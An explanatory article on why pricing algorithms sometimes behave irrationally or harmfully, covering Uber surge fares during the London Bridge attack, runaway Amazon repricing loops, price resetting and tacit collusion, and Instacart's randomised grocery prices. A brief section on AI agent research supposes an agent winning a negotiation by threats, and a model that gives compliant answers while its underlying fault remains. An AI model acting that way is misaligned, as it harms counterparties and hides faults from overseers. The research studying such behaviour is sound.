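# When business algorithms behave irrationally or harmfully, and how the cause is found

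## Why a working program can look irrational

Firms now leave many routine decisions to programs. Software sets fares and grocery prices, trades shares, makes offers on houses, ranks patients for extra care and picks who sees a job advertisement. Most of these decisions cause no trouble, but occasionally one looks senseless or hurts people, and someone has to work out why. Sometimes the cause is a bug. In other cases the program ran as its makers wrote it, and the cause was the goal they set, the data they supplied, or other programs acting in the same market.

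Uber's pricing program was working as designed when it raised fares during the London Bridge attack of 3 June 2017. Under dynamic pricing, better known as surge pricing, the program multiplies the normal fare when ride requests in an area exceed the available cars. That night, three men drove a van into pedestrians and then attacked people around Borough Market with knives. People opened the app to get away, and fares rose. One rider reported a fare of 2.1 times the usual and called it "Lower than low" in a post reproduced in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017). Bertini and Koenigsberg, in *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms*, put the jump at more than 200% over 43 minutes. A multiplier of 2.1 is a rise of 110%, so they may have meant that fares reached more than 200% of normal.

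The fact-checking site Snopes concluded that fares rose automatically. An Uber spokesperson told Snopes that the company switched off dynamic pricing in the area around the attack at 10:50 p.m., and across central London about an hour and a half after the first reports. HuffPost wrote that fares appeared inflated for as long as two hours. The accounts are nearly consistent, since Uber suspended dynamic pricing in stages, starting near the attack. The next day, Uber's London manager, Elvidge (2017), announced in *London Bridge Attack* that rides from the area would be free.

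According to this account, Uber's program raised the price because requests surged, as it would have done when a concert ended, and nobody at Uber decided to charge frightened people more.

### Objectives, constraints, proxies and loops

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) divides a pricing algorithm into input data, rules that turn the data into a price, and the resulting price, with the firm monitoring and adjusting each step. The objective is the quantity that the makers built the program to maximize or minimize, such as profit, clicks or forecast error. Some programs contain only a rule and no such quantity, in which case the objective is whatever the rule's author wanted it to achieve. A constraint is a limit that the program must respect no matter how much crossing it would improve the objective.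 For example, Fortune (2022) reported after a shooting in the New York subway that Uber's policy was to cap fares immediately in an area hit by a major emergency.

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. The number of requests on Uber's app is a proxy for people's wish to travel, and a request from someone leaving a pub adds as much to it as a request from someone running from an attacker.

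In a feedback loop, a program's output changes the data that it, or another program, acts on next. Surge pricing contains a loop by design. A higher fare brings out drivers and deters some riders, which changes the next count of cars and requests, and the fare changes again. Slides from the university course ORIE 5355 describe prices that update every two minutes. Schneier's *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing* relays a study, drawing on interviews in London and New York, in which drivers exploited the loop by logging off together to create an apparent shortage of cars and waiting for the fare to rise.

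### Irrational and harmful are different complaints

People who were angry about London Bridge treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether the program failed by its own objective, which would make its behaviour irrational in the sense used here. The second is whether it hurt someone, which would make it harmful. All four combinations of answers occur, so answering one question doesn't settle the other.

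On an ordinary evening, surge pricing meets its objective and benefits riders as a group. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that surge pricing on UberX, the company's standard service, left American riders $6.8 billion better off in 2015, measured as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. The figure excludes drivers and doesn't mean that every rider gained. At London Bridge, the program also met its objective, but it charged people double to leave a dangerous place.

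One program failed and did harm in New York in the first hours of 2015. The ORIE 5355 slides describe a glitch that left the surge multiplier stuck at 1 from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m., one of the busiest times of the year. Fares stayed at their normal level, which might have looked generous, but service deteriorated severely. The remaining combination is failure without much harm, which people often share as a joke. For example, two sellers' programs on Amazon raised the price of a book to $23.7 million, which nobody was going to pay.

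The program's objective can differ from the firm's. If Uber wanted riders to trust it for years, then London Bridge was a failure for Uber even though the program balanced requests and cars as intended. Marco Bertini argues in Esade's *The problems with pricing algorithms* that customers draw conclusions about a company from its prices, and that pricing algorithms typically don't account for this. "Irrational" therefore has to mean irrational by the program's objective, whether or not the firm regrets the result.

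### What an outsider cannot see

Outsiders can judge a program by its own objective only if they know what that objective is, and they seldom do. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues observed in *Machine behaviour* (2019) that the public can often see only the inputs and outputs of commercial systems, and that even the source code may not be enough to predict what a program will do.

The information that the program used is usually also hidden. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*, a Russian-language report relaying The Guardian, describes two London drivers who were offered £27 and £23 for the same job. The driver offered £23 blamed his record of accepting cheap trips. Uber denied that a driver's history caused such gaps and attributed them to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing. The two offers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

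Hidden constraints can also make pricing look irrational. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that changed its prices only twice a year, because printing and replacing paper price tags took too much labour to do more often. Management knew the policy was a poor response to demand, but anyone who saw the prices stay the same through the high season would have concluded that management was ignoring demand.

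A working program can also look irrational because of its time horizon, the period over which it adds up gains and losses. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a trading program trained to maximise long-term profit that picks up peculiar short-term strategies along the way. Someone who watched it trade for one afternoon would see only those short-term strategies.

### Inferring aims from choices

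Economists had this problem long before anyone needed to diagnose a program, because they cannot look inside a shopper's head either. They infer what people want from what they choose when they could have chosen something else, a method called revealed preference. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that, in the standard case, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket she bought.

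Without some restriction on what the shopper might want, every possible record of purchases fits the theory. If she is indifferent between all baskets, for example, no choice she makes can count against it. Someone can also explain any single odd choice by naming an aim that it serves. A program's selling at a loss may serve the aim of gaining market share, and its overpaying for houses may serve the aim of owning them.

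So a diagnosis needs a restriction on the aims allowed, and it needs several choices. A mild restriction is that more of a good is always better than less. One purchase still passes, whatever it is. Two purchases can fail. Imagine a program that buys packets of coffee and tea for a café and spends £9 a week:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Cost of 4 coffee + 1 tea | Cost of 1 coffee + 4 tea |
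|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £9 (bought) | £6 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | £6 | £9 (bought) |

In week 1 the program could have bought the tea-heavy basket for £6 and spent the remaining £3 on an extra packet of each. It bought the coffee-heavy basket instead, so if more is better, it must rank that basket strictly above the tea-heavy one. In week 2 the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No fixed aim of the permitted kind can produce both purchases.

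Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that only contradictions of this sort can rule out such an aim. A contradiction can take more than two steps, as when basket A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. A finite list of purchases fits some aim that always ranks more above less if and only if it contains no such circle. Strictly, a circle counts only if at least one basket in it was definitely cheaper than the one bought, not equal in cost. A computer can check a list quickly because the test reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

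The severity of a contradiction can also be measured. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies Afriat's test to AI models, describes an index from 0 to 1 that is found by shrinking every budget by the same factor until the contradiction disappears. In the café, that factor is two-thirds (£6 out of £9), so the program's choices could fit a steady aim only if we suppose it wasted a third of its money each week.

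A program that consistently pursues the wrong goal can still pass the test. Failing doesn't identify a cause. The café program may be faulty, its owner may have changed the instructions between the weeks, or it may be trying out baskets to see what sells. The test is also harder to set up outside a shop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when researchers run such tests on language models, the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. The theory assumes a single buyer with an explicit budget, and a prompt only loosely matches that description.

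Still, the basic lesson applies to Uber. Its prices also surge on ordinary busy nights, when nobody is afraid. A rule based on ride requests and available cars explains those surges much better than an aim of profiting from fear, although that aim would fit the night of the attack if it were considered alone.

### Seven candidate explanations

When a program's behaviour looks wrong from outside, the explanation will usually be one of the following, or a mixture.

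1. Broken code: the program does not carry out the procedure that its makers intended, as with the multiplier stuck at 1.
2. Wrong objective: the program carries out its instructions, but the quantity it pursues leaves out or misstates something that the firm or the public cares about.
3. Exploration: the program, or the firm running it, tries an option that may not be the best in order to learn what it yields, as a grocery service does when it randomises prices.
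4. Strategy towards rivals: an action that loses money today pays off through the way competitors respond to it.
5. Interaction between programs: each program follows a rule that is sensible by itself, and the rules in combination produce something that no one designed.
6. Changed or selected cases: the program meets cases unlike those its makers built it on, because the world has moved or because the people on the other side choose which cases to bring.
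7. Missing context: a fact that would be plain to any person on the scene never reaches the program.

The London Bridge case seems to involve the program's instructions as well as missing context. The inputs were requests and cars and did not include the news, but an earlier episode suggests that better information would not have been enough. According to Snopes, Uber's fares rose during a hostage-taking in Sydney in December 2014, and the company at first defended the increase as a way to bring out more drivers. It later apologised for not having stopped surge pricing immediately. People at the company knew the context, and the fares still stayed up for a time. In neither city did the instructions seem to make an automatic exception for emergencies. This explanation is an inference from two episodes and press descriptions of the system, and records of what the program received each minute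 could still overturn it.

Such records matter because different causes can produce the same result. Fares may surge because many more people are requesting rides or because drivers have logged off together. The rider sees the same multiplier either way, so separate counts of requests and cars are needed to identify the cause.

### Studying programs by their behaviour

In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues proposed making this kind of inquiry a scientific field. They argued that the people who study a program are mostly those who built it, and that builders tend to check whether it does its intended job. They wanted researchers to study programs as biologists study animals, with experiments and field observation. They borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour: what mechanism triggers a behaviour, how the individual acquired it, what function it serves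 that makes it persist, and how ancestry shaped it.

The mechanism of surge pricing compares ride requests with available cars, and engineers wrote it into the program. Its function is to balance the market, which gives the firm a reason to keep the program. Its history explains some of the detail. According to the ORIE 5355 slides, Uber began in 2011 with surge pricing across a whole city and by 2015 had moved to much smaller areas and shorter periods, so fares could change sharply around a single bridge.

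Rahwan and colleagues also separated three scales of study: one machine, many machines acting on each other, and machines mixed with people. At the first scale, a researcher can compare one program across different conditions, or several programs under the same conditions. Outsiders have since made both sorts of comparison with ride-hailing. Kellogg College's *Kellogg Fellows’ research reveals problems with algorithmic pricing* describes how an Oxford team collected over 1.5 million trips from 258 Uber drivers and compared conditions before and after dynamic pricing arrived. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* presents an investigation of Uber and Lyft that found customers got very different prices for the same rides.

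More recent work applies the programme to agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) calls for studying them through observation and deliberate intervention, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens its chapter on behaviour with the 2019 proposal. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, object to judging agents by results alone. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats, and a score that records only the discount cannot distinguish them. The paper proposes varying the surroundings and watching how the sequence of actions changes.

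*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) offers a rule of thumb for locating the cause. If an agent's behaviour shifts when its role, its objective or the rules around it are changed, the cause probably lies in those arrangements. If the behaviour persists, the cause is more likely to lie in the underlying model. The paper describes only what each pattern suggests, so the rule narrows the search without settling it. The distinction matters for repair because, when the fault is in the model, a stricter instruction may produce compliant answers and leave the fault in place.

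## Amazon sellers' repricing programs

Amazon lets outside sellers list goods on its site, often several sellers for the same item. Many of them use a repricing program, which checks rivals' offers and sets prices by a rule such as "2% below the cheapest". According to Popescu's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, a seller with hundreds of thousands of products has little choice but to use such a program, because nobody can watch that many prices by hand. Most of the rules are simple, and an outsider can sometimes work one out from the prices alone.

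### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that 15 used copies were listed from $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other new copy as $2,198,177.95. Eisen at first suspected a joke, but the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had received over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings respectively in the previous year.

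The next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eisen divided bordeebook's price by profnath's and got 1.270589, the same ratio as on the first day. He kept watching and saw that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This continued for a week.

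Eisen never saw either program, but this part of his finding is about as firm as an inference from outside can be. People who set prices by hand don't reproduce a ratio to six decimal places day after day. Applying both multipliers twice, starting from the first day's prices, also gives $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen recorded.

If bordeebook's price is *p*, profnath's next price is 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.2684*p*. Each cycle therefore adds almost 27%, and after *n* cycles the price is *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. Ten cycles multiply the price by about 10.78, raising it from $2,198,177.95 to approximately the peak of $23,698,655.93.

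| Cycles completed | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

At this rate the price doubles about every three days. Going from $100 to the price on the first day takes 42 cycles, so the two programs may have been raising the price for six weeks before anyone in the lab looked. Nobody recorded the prices during those weeks, and the estimate assumes that the rules never changed.

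Neither rule is dangerous by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's price would have settled just below the rival's and bordeebook's 27% above it. Together, the rules form a feedback loop that multiplies prices by the product of their two multipliers every cycle. Prices grow exponentially if that product is above 1, shrink toward zero if it is below 1, and stay constant if it is exactly 1. For example, two sellers who each price 1% below the other multiply the price by 0.9801 every cycle, which halves it in about 35 cycles.

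A repricing rule can refer to a rival's price and still lead to a stable price. Popescu describes a rule for a seller with better customer ratings than its competitor, which charges a fixed amount plus a percentage of the competitor's price. Suppose the seller charges $10 plus 30% of the competitor's price, and the competitor always prices 2% below the seller. Each full cycle of repricing shrinks any change in the seller's price to 29.4% of its size, so the price settles at about $14.16 wherever it starts.

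### Why price above a rival?

A seller with one new copy to sell would want it to be the cheapest new copy, even if only slightly, so profnath's rule is easy to understand. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because it ensured that the same book was always available for less on the same page.

Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book, but had listed it after seeing another seller's copy and was relying on its ratings to attract a buyer. In that case, it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so its price had to cover what profnath charged and leave a profit, which a 27% markup would do.

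This is only a guess. Eisen also considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a long record, though he doubted that many would. Popescu's modelling, in which a seller with better ratings can do well by charging a premium, gives that explanation some support. Both explanations predict the same multiplier, so observing more prices could not decide between them. Ordering the book while it was still cheap might have settled the question if the parcel had arrived from profnath.

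Whatever the answer, the prices spiraled because each program based its price on the other's and neither had an upper limit. A maximum on either side would have stopped both. The programs still worked according to their own rules, and profnath's copy remained the cheapest new one at $18.65 million.

Someone eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and The Register (2011) found bordeebook asking $956.98 the following Tuesday, for what it described as a used copy. Applying the old multipliers to $134.97 doesn't produce either figure exactly, so someone may have adjusted a price or a setting in between. Still, a sevenfold rise in a week suggests that the loop was still running.

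### Goods for a penny

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, goods from sellers who used a program called RepricerExpress appeared on Amazon's British site for as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The video-game retailer Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Another merchant, whom EcommerceBytes quoted, put the loss at £100,000 of stock in two hours and expected to go bankrupt.

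Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of orders immediately. According to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014), it could not cancel orders it had already shipped and charged for. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses were the most vulnerable, because Amazon could pack and ship an order before they knew about it.

The cause of this fall is much less certain than the cause of the fly book's price. Popescu attributes it to a rule that priced each item slightly below its competitors, which would make it a downward version of the fly book's spiral. But RepricerExpress let sellers set a minimum price, and Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the program was never supposed to go below it. A price war between working programs would have stopped at those minimums, so the safeguard must have failed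 too, whatever pushed the prices down.

The company's statement doesn't explain how prices fell to 1p. In the text that ChannelX (2014) printed, the chief executive, Brendan Doherty, wrote that a problem with the software "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" and promised to keep investigating. The company had stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour of the first reports, before it could explain the error. A log of the prices it sent would probably identify the cause. The log would show each price falling in many small steps if programs were undercutting each other after the minimums failed, or in a single drop to 1p if a fault sent the wrong number.

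### Rice, beans and flour

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, shoppers complained about what Amazon sellers were charging for basic foods. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, collected examples. Black beans went from $3.17 to $24.50 and some flour from $22 to $110, while a five-pound bag of Nishiki rice swung between $10 and $60 within two months.

The Markup accepted that demand explained part of this. People were suddenly eating at home, and manufacturers of staples couldn't expand quickly. Fleischmann's sold two to three weeks' supply of yeast almost instantly. The Markup argued that repricing programs made the swings worse as sellers competed for the Buy Box, the spot on a product page that holds the offer a shopper gets by clicking "Add to Cart". It cited Northeastern University researchers who tracked more than 16,000 items in a 2016 study and found that sellers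 with pricing programs changed some prices tens or hundreds of times a day.

That account is plausible, but The Markup published it in a newsletter with a handful of price histories and did not attempt a systematic study. One product's price history can't show whether a shortage or a loop raised the price, because both have that effect. Eisen could identify a loop because he had prices from two sellers, and the ratio between them stayed constant as the prices changed. For the rice, an investigator would need each seller's hourly prices and preferably its stock levels. If prices kept rising while stocks were ample and demand was flat, the repricing programs would be the more likely cause.

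### Raising the price on purpose

Some sellers' programs regularly jump to a price well above their rivals' and lose sales as a result. This is usually a setting the seller has switched on, rather than an error like the fly book's price.

Suppose two sellers offer the same shoe, and each one's program prices it 10 cents below the other. The programs drive the price down until one of them reaches its minimum. Now suppose one seller also uses a technique called resetting, in which its program raises the price back to $40 when it reaches $30. That seller sells nothing for a while, but the rival's program, still following its rule, then moves to $39.90. The first program drops to $39.80, and the slow descent starts again. Both sellers' prices are now well above $30 most of the time, even though the sellers have not communicated.

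A seller who raises its price so that a competitor's program will follow loses the fewest sales at night, when few people are buying. Popescu describes a seller who knows that a competitor updates its prices at 6 a.m. and so keeps its own price high overnight. The competitor's program copies the high price, and the seller then drops slightly below it and sells at a good margin during the day.

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* is the main study of real sellers. It uses data from a company that reprices on behalf of Amazon sellers. Amazon notifies the company whenever an offer changes on a product that one of its clients sells, and the data include about 1.3 billion of these notices from August 2018 to March 2020. Sellers who began using a repricing program cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, which was good for shoppers. But in markets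 with fewer than six serious competitors, the adoption of resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

To find resets among so many prices, Musolff defined a price cycle strictly. The price must fall at every step between two peaks of similar height, in at least seven steps and without long pauses. A cycle counts only if it belongs to a run of at least four. This definition excludes many real cycles, but noise seldom meets it. Because cycling requires at least two sellers, real cycles should tend to occur together on the same product, while random fluctuations in one seller's price would be unrelated to those in another's. Exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49% of the time, but when at least one was cycling, the chance that there were two was 35.31%.

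Musolff measured the effect on prices using separate evidence, the company's record of when each seller switched resetting on. He aligned thousands of offers by that day and compared prices before and after, a method called an event study. The resetting seller's own daily maximum price rose at once, by about 13%. Competitors' maximum prices did not change that day, but were about 3% higher after 60 days and 8% higher after 90. The price in the Buy Box followed a similar course. A general rise in costs would tend to raise all sellers' prices together, but here the competitors' prices rose later.

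Musolff also asks how high such prices would go if each seller chose its settings well. In the model, one seller resets its price upward and the other only undercuts. If the first seller resets too often, it loses sales for a while after each jump, but if it waits too long, the price falls too low to earn much. The best cycle is one whose top and bottom prices are equally profitable. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and sells 20 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. It sells 4 units at $16 and 16 units at $4, earning $64 either way. A steady slide from $16 to $4 averages $10, which is also what a seller with no competitors would charge, so what looks like a price war between two programs can produce the monopoly price on average.

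In theory, the arrangement is fragile. In the model, the price falls to cost if both sellers only undercut, or if both reset. A second undercutting seller can also break the cycle, because the two undercutting programs keep undercutting each other instead of following the price jump. The data partly support this, since Musolff found weaker and less clear effects on competitors in markets with many sellers.

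Sellers chose when to switch resetting on, so something else that changed at the same time could account for part of the rise. The records come from one company's clients. Only 4,035 offers had sales and cost figures for the period around the start of repricing, and Musolff warns that these were not typical, so the study is much better evidence about prices than about profits. Cycling was also still relatively rare in Musolff's data, although every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricing program. That rarity is only partly reassuring, because two programs that simply match each other's prices could also end up near the monopoly price. Their prices would stay flat, so a search for cycles would miss them.

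Bramante used a purpose-built program to test commercial repricing programs on an online marketplace. They were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under some conditions. Sellers enter the rules for these programs by hand, whereas some other pricing programs learn to keep prices high by trial and error. Companies that sell repricing software may encourage collusive rules. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) observes that a client who avoids price wars makes more money and is more likely to keep subscribing. It also describes an experiment on whether warnings about price wars, advice from a language model and ready-made settings lead sellers to choose such rules.

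### Telling an accident from a strategy

An observer can learn very little from a single price jump, because Bordeebook's program and a resetting program both raise their price above a rival's, and the rival's program follows in both cases. The two programs differ in the timing and range of their price changes over several cycles.

| | Runaway rules | Software fault | Deliberate reset |
|---|---|---|---|
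| Where the price turns round | Nowhere, until someone steps in or it hits a limit | Wherever the fault leaves it | Near the same top and bottom each time |
| When it jumps | Whenever the rule next runs | When the fault begins | At set times or at a set minimum, often at night |
| What follows a jump up | A still higher jump | Usually a correction by hand | Small cuts below the rival |
| Which products | Those where the particular rules meet | Many unrelated ones at once | Those for which the seller chose the setting |

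For someone who can see only prices, the most telling of these is what happens after the jump. A resetting program gives up sales for an hour or a night, then undercuts its rival to win them back. Bordeebook's program never undercut profnath's, so its higher price couldn't have been a way to win later sales of the book.

An investigator with access to the software can check whether a sudden price increase comes from a setting the seller chose rather than a malfunction. Musolff examined the menus of the leading repricing programs and found that most offered some form of price reset. One called Informed has an option that returns the price to its maximum during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". SellerSnap offers a "Yo-Yo" rule, and the example on its site raises the price to the maximum for 20 minutes in every 180.

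## Instacart's randomised grocery prices

Instacart, an American service for ordering groceries from local stores, showed different shoppers different prices for the same item at the same time, unlike repricing programs on Amazon, which change the price for everyone. On 9 December 2025 the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative published *Same Cart, Different Price*, a study it ran with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. The study found that a dozen Lucerne eggs at one Safeway supermarket in Washington, D.C., were offered to different shoppers at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79.

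Instacart said the different egg prices were part of an experiment. To a shopper they look arbitrary, because the eggs come from the same shelf and a store that can sell them for $4.79 seems to give up 80 cents by offering them to someone else for $3.99.

### What a seller learns by varying a price

A seller that never varies a price cannot learn how demand responds to it. Suppose a dozen eggs cost a shop $3.00, and 30% of the people who look at them buy at $3.99. The shop earns 99 cents on each sale, or about $0.30 for each person who looks (0.30 × $0.99). Its sales records at that price won't show how many people would buy at $4.79. If it shows some shoppers the higher price and 26% of them buy, it learns that it could earn about $0.47 per person (0.26 × $1.79).

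Exploring prices this way costs money. In this example, the shop loses about 17 cents in expected profit for every person who sees $3.99 during the test, though it can't know that beforehand. It also can't stop after a few sales, because with 20 people at each price, the wrong price would come out ahead by chance roughly one time in five. With 300 people at each price, that would almost never happen.

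Showing both egg prices at once, to shoppers picked at random, spreads the effects of a holiday or a rival's sale evenly over the two groups. If the shop instead charged $3.99 one week and $4.79 the next, such an event could change how many eggs people bought in just one of those weeks. Random selection also means that no shopper can work out why she got her price, because it doesn't depend on anything about her.

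The calculation counts only the profit on eggs during the test. A shopper who discovers that her neighbour paid less may do all her shopping elsewhere, and a short test of egg sales would miss most of that loss.

Instacart acquired its testing technology by buying a company called Eversight in 2022. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that it had offered price tests to retailers since 2023. In marketing quoted by Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart claims that the software can raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%, and tells retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Publicly, Instacart emphasised that the results could show retailers where to lower prices, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. A test can favour either the higher or the lower price. If only 10%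 of shoppers had bought eggs at $4.79, the shop in the example would have earned 18 cents per person and kept the lower price.

### Filling the same basket at the same time

The researchers had no access to Instacart's software, so they arranged for many people to check its prices at the same time. In September 2025 they ran one test at each of five stores: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. For four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call for about an hour and were told to choose the specified store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets, take screenshots of the prices and stop before paying. They also filled in a survey about themselves.

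Having participants shop at the same time ruled out the most ordinary explanation for a price difference, that the price had changed between one look and the next. The researchers used screenshots to check that everyone had the right store and box size. They used pickup orders to keep delivery from affecting prices, except in the Target tests, where participants entered the store's own address for delivery so that they all had the same destination.

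Location was harder to control, since people on a video call could be anywhere in the country. For the fifth test, the participants sat in one conference room, about a mile from the second Washington Safeway. The results were indistinguishable from those of the online tests, with prices still differing between people in the same room. Only 14 of the participants supplied usable data, so the test could not rule out that location sometimes affects prices.

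The researchers collected prices from 437 people and analysed 193 submissions, 179 from the online tests and 14 from the room. They discarded the rest as incomplete or incorrect, for example because a screenshot was missing or showed the wrong product. Discarding more than half the submissions makes the share of shoppers at each price less certain, but it is unlikely to have created the price differences, because screenshots document every remaining price.

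Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%, as with a box of corn flakes that cost some shoppers $2.99 and others $3.69. The differences didn't cancel out over a whole basket:

| Store | Lowest total reported | Highest total reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
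| Safeway, Washington (online test) or its counterpart | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| The other Washington Safeway | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

Groundwork Collaborative reports an average difference of about 7%. The differences between the totals in the table average 6.3%, perhaps because the published text doesn't list every total that shoppers saw.

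Shoppers also fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. Nearly everyone at the Saint Paul store belonged to one of seven groups, and another store had only four. If the program had drawn a price separately for each item and shopper, then 15 items with just two prices each would have allowed 32,768 different baskets, and hardly any two shoppers would have matched. It must have assigned prices in blocks. One shopper whose basket had the lowest total saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, so a shopper could get low prices in some blocks and high prices in others.

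In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The researchers excluded this check from their main figures.

### Random or personal?

Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The price groups were consistent with this, but they would have been equally consistent with a program that sorted people by income, so the researchers checked the survey answers for signs of personal pricing.

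The researchers first compared the average prices seen by people grouped by age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart, and tested whether each gap was larger than chance would commonly produce. They then fitted regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay fixed. One set of regressions included only past use of Instacart, and another added age, income, gender and race. Some compared whole baskets, and others compared prices for the same item. All the differences were small and statistically insignificant. Kundu (2025), in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, described the prices as varying by customer profile, which the study did not find.

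Random assignment would produce a null result like this, but so could other arrangements. The online tests were small, with about 45 usable participants each on average. If baskets varied as much as those in North Canton, researchers comparing two equal groups would struggle to distinguish a gap of less than about $1.30 from chance. That is 1.5% of the basket, enough to matter to a family over a year. Pooling the stores makes the comparison more sensitive, but the researchers didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so their analysis of past use covers only the two Target stores.

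The survey also covered only part of what Instacart could know about a customer. Groundwork Collaborative cites company documents that describe targeting offers by a customer's in-store shopping habits or distance from a competing store, and other material lists purchase history as a possible factor in experiments. This capability doesn't prove that Instacart used such data to set item prices, but a test for differences by age, race, gender and income could miss pricing based on purchase history. Participants who opened an account for the study had no Instacart purchase history that could have affected their prices.

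The volunteers were also unusual, in that many were active Consumer Reports members and all could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at the same time. If they were more alike than Instacart's customers are, there would have been fewer differences between them on which to base personal prices.

Instacart's records of how it assigned each customer would settle whether personal data affected the prices customers saw. An outsider could partly test this by opening many new accounts with identical details and having them shop at the same time. If those accounts landed in different price groups, personal data would be an unlikely reason. The outsider could then change one detail, such as the home address, on half the accounts and see whether their prices shifted. Neither test would show how the program treated customers with years of past orders.

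Discounts are a separate matter, because Instacart acknowledged that food brands using its advertising product may use behavioural data to set them. Everyone at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. The researchers couldn't explain the variation. It may have been a test of whether a bigger apparent discount sells more ketchup, which would mean exploring how the price is displayed instead of the price itself.

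It is also unclear who was running the price tests. Instacart said that retailers control their own prices and that only ten of them ran tests. But Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. So Instacart itself apparently ran two of the five tests.

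### Would it cost a family $1,200 a year?

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Instacart puts grocery spending at $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four people, and 7% of that is $1,220. The 7% is the gap between the highest and lowest basket totals, so the $1,220 is the difference between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest.

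In North Canton, 13% of shoppers saw a total of $90.47, 21% saw $87.91, and nearly 63% saw $84.43 or $84.81. The few others presumably saw the remaining total, $84.92. The average is about $86.08, or 2% above the lowest. A household that the program reassigned at random for each order would therefore pay roughly $340 more for a year's groceries than one that always got the lowest total.

Even the $340 is a loss only if everyone would have paid the lowest price without the experiment. Instacart said that most customers see "the standard price", but an outsider can't tell which price that is. For a box of Wheat Thins in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the other 38% got a discount. In North Canton, most people saw totals near the bottom of the range, so the store may have been testing increases there.

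The effect on shoppers' annual bills also depends on how long they stayed in the same groups. The researchers tested each store once, so they couldn't see whether the shoppers with the most expensive baskets would have had them again a month later. If Instacart kept people in the same groups all year, those charged the most could have paid close to $1,200 more than those charged the least, provided they bought all their groceries through Instacart at stores running such tests. Reassigning people often would have brought their annual bills much closer together.

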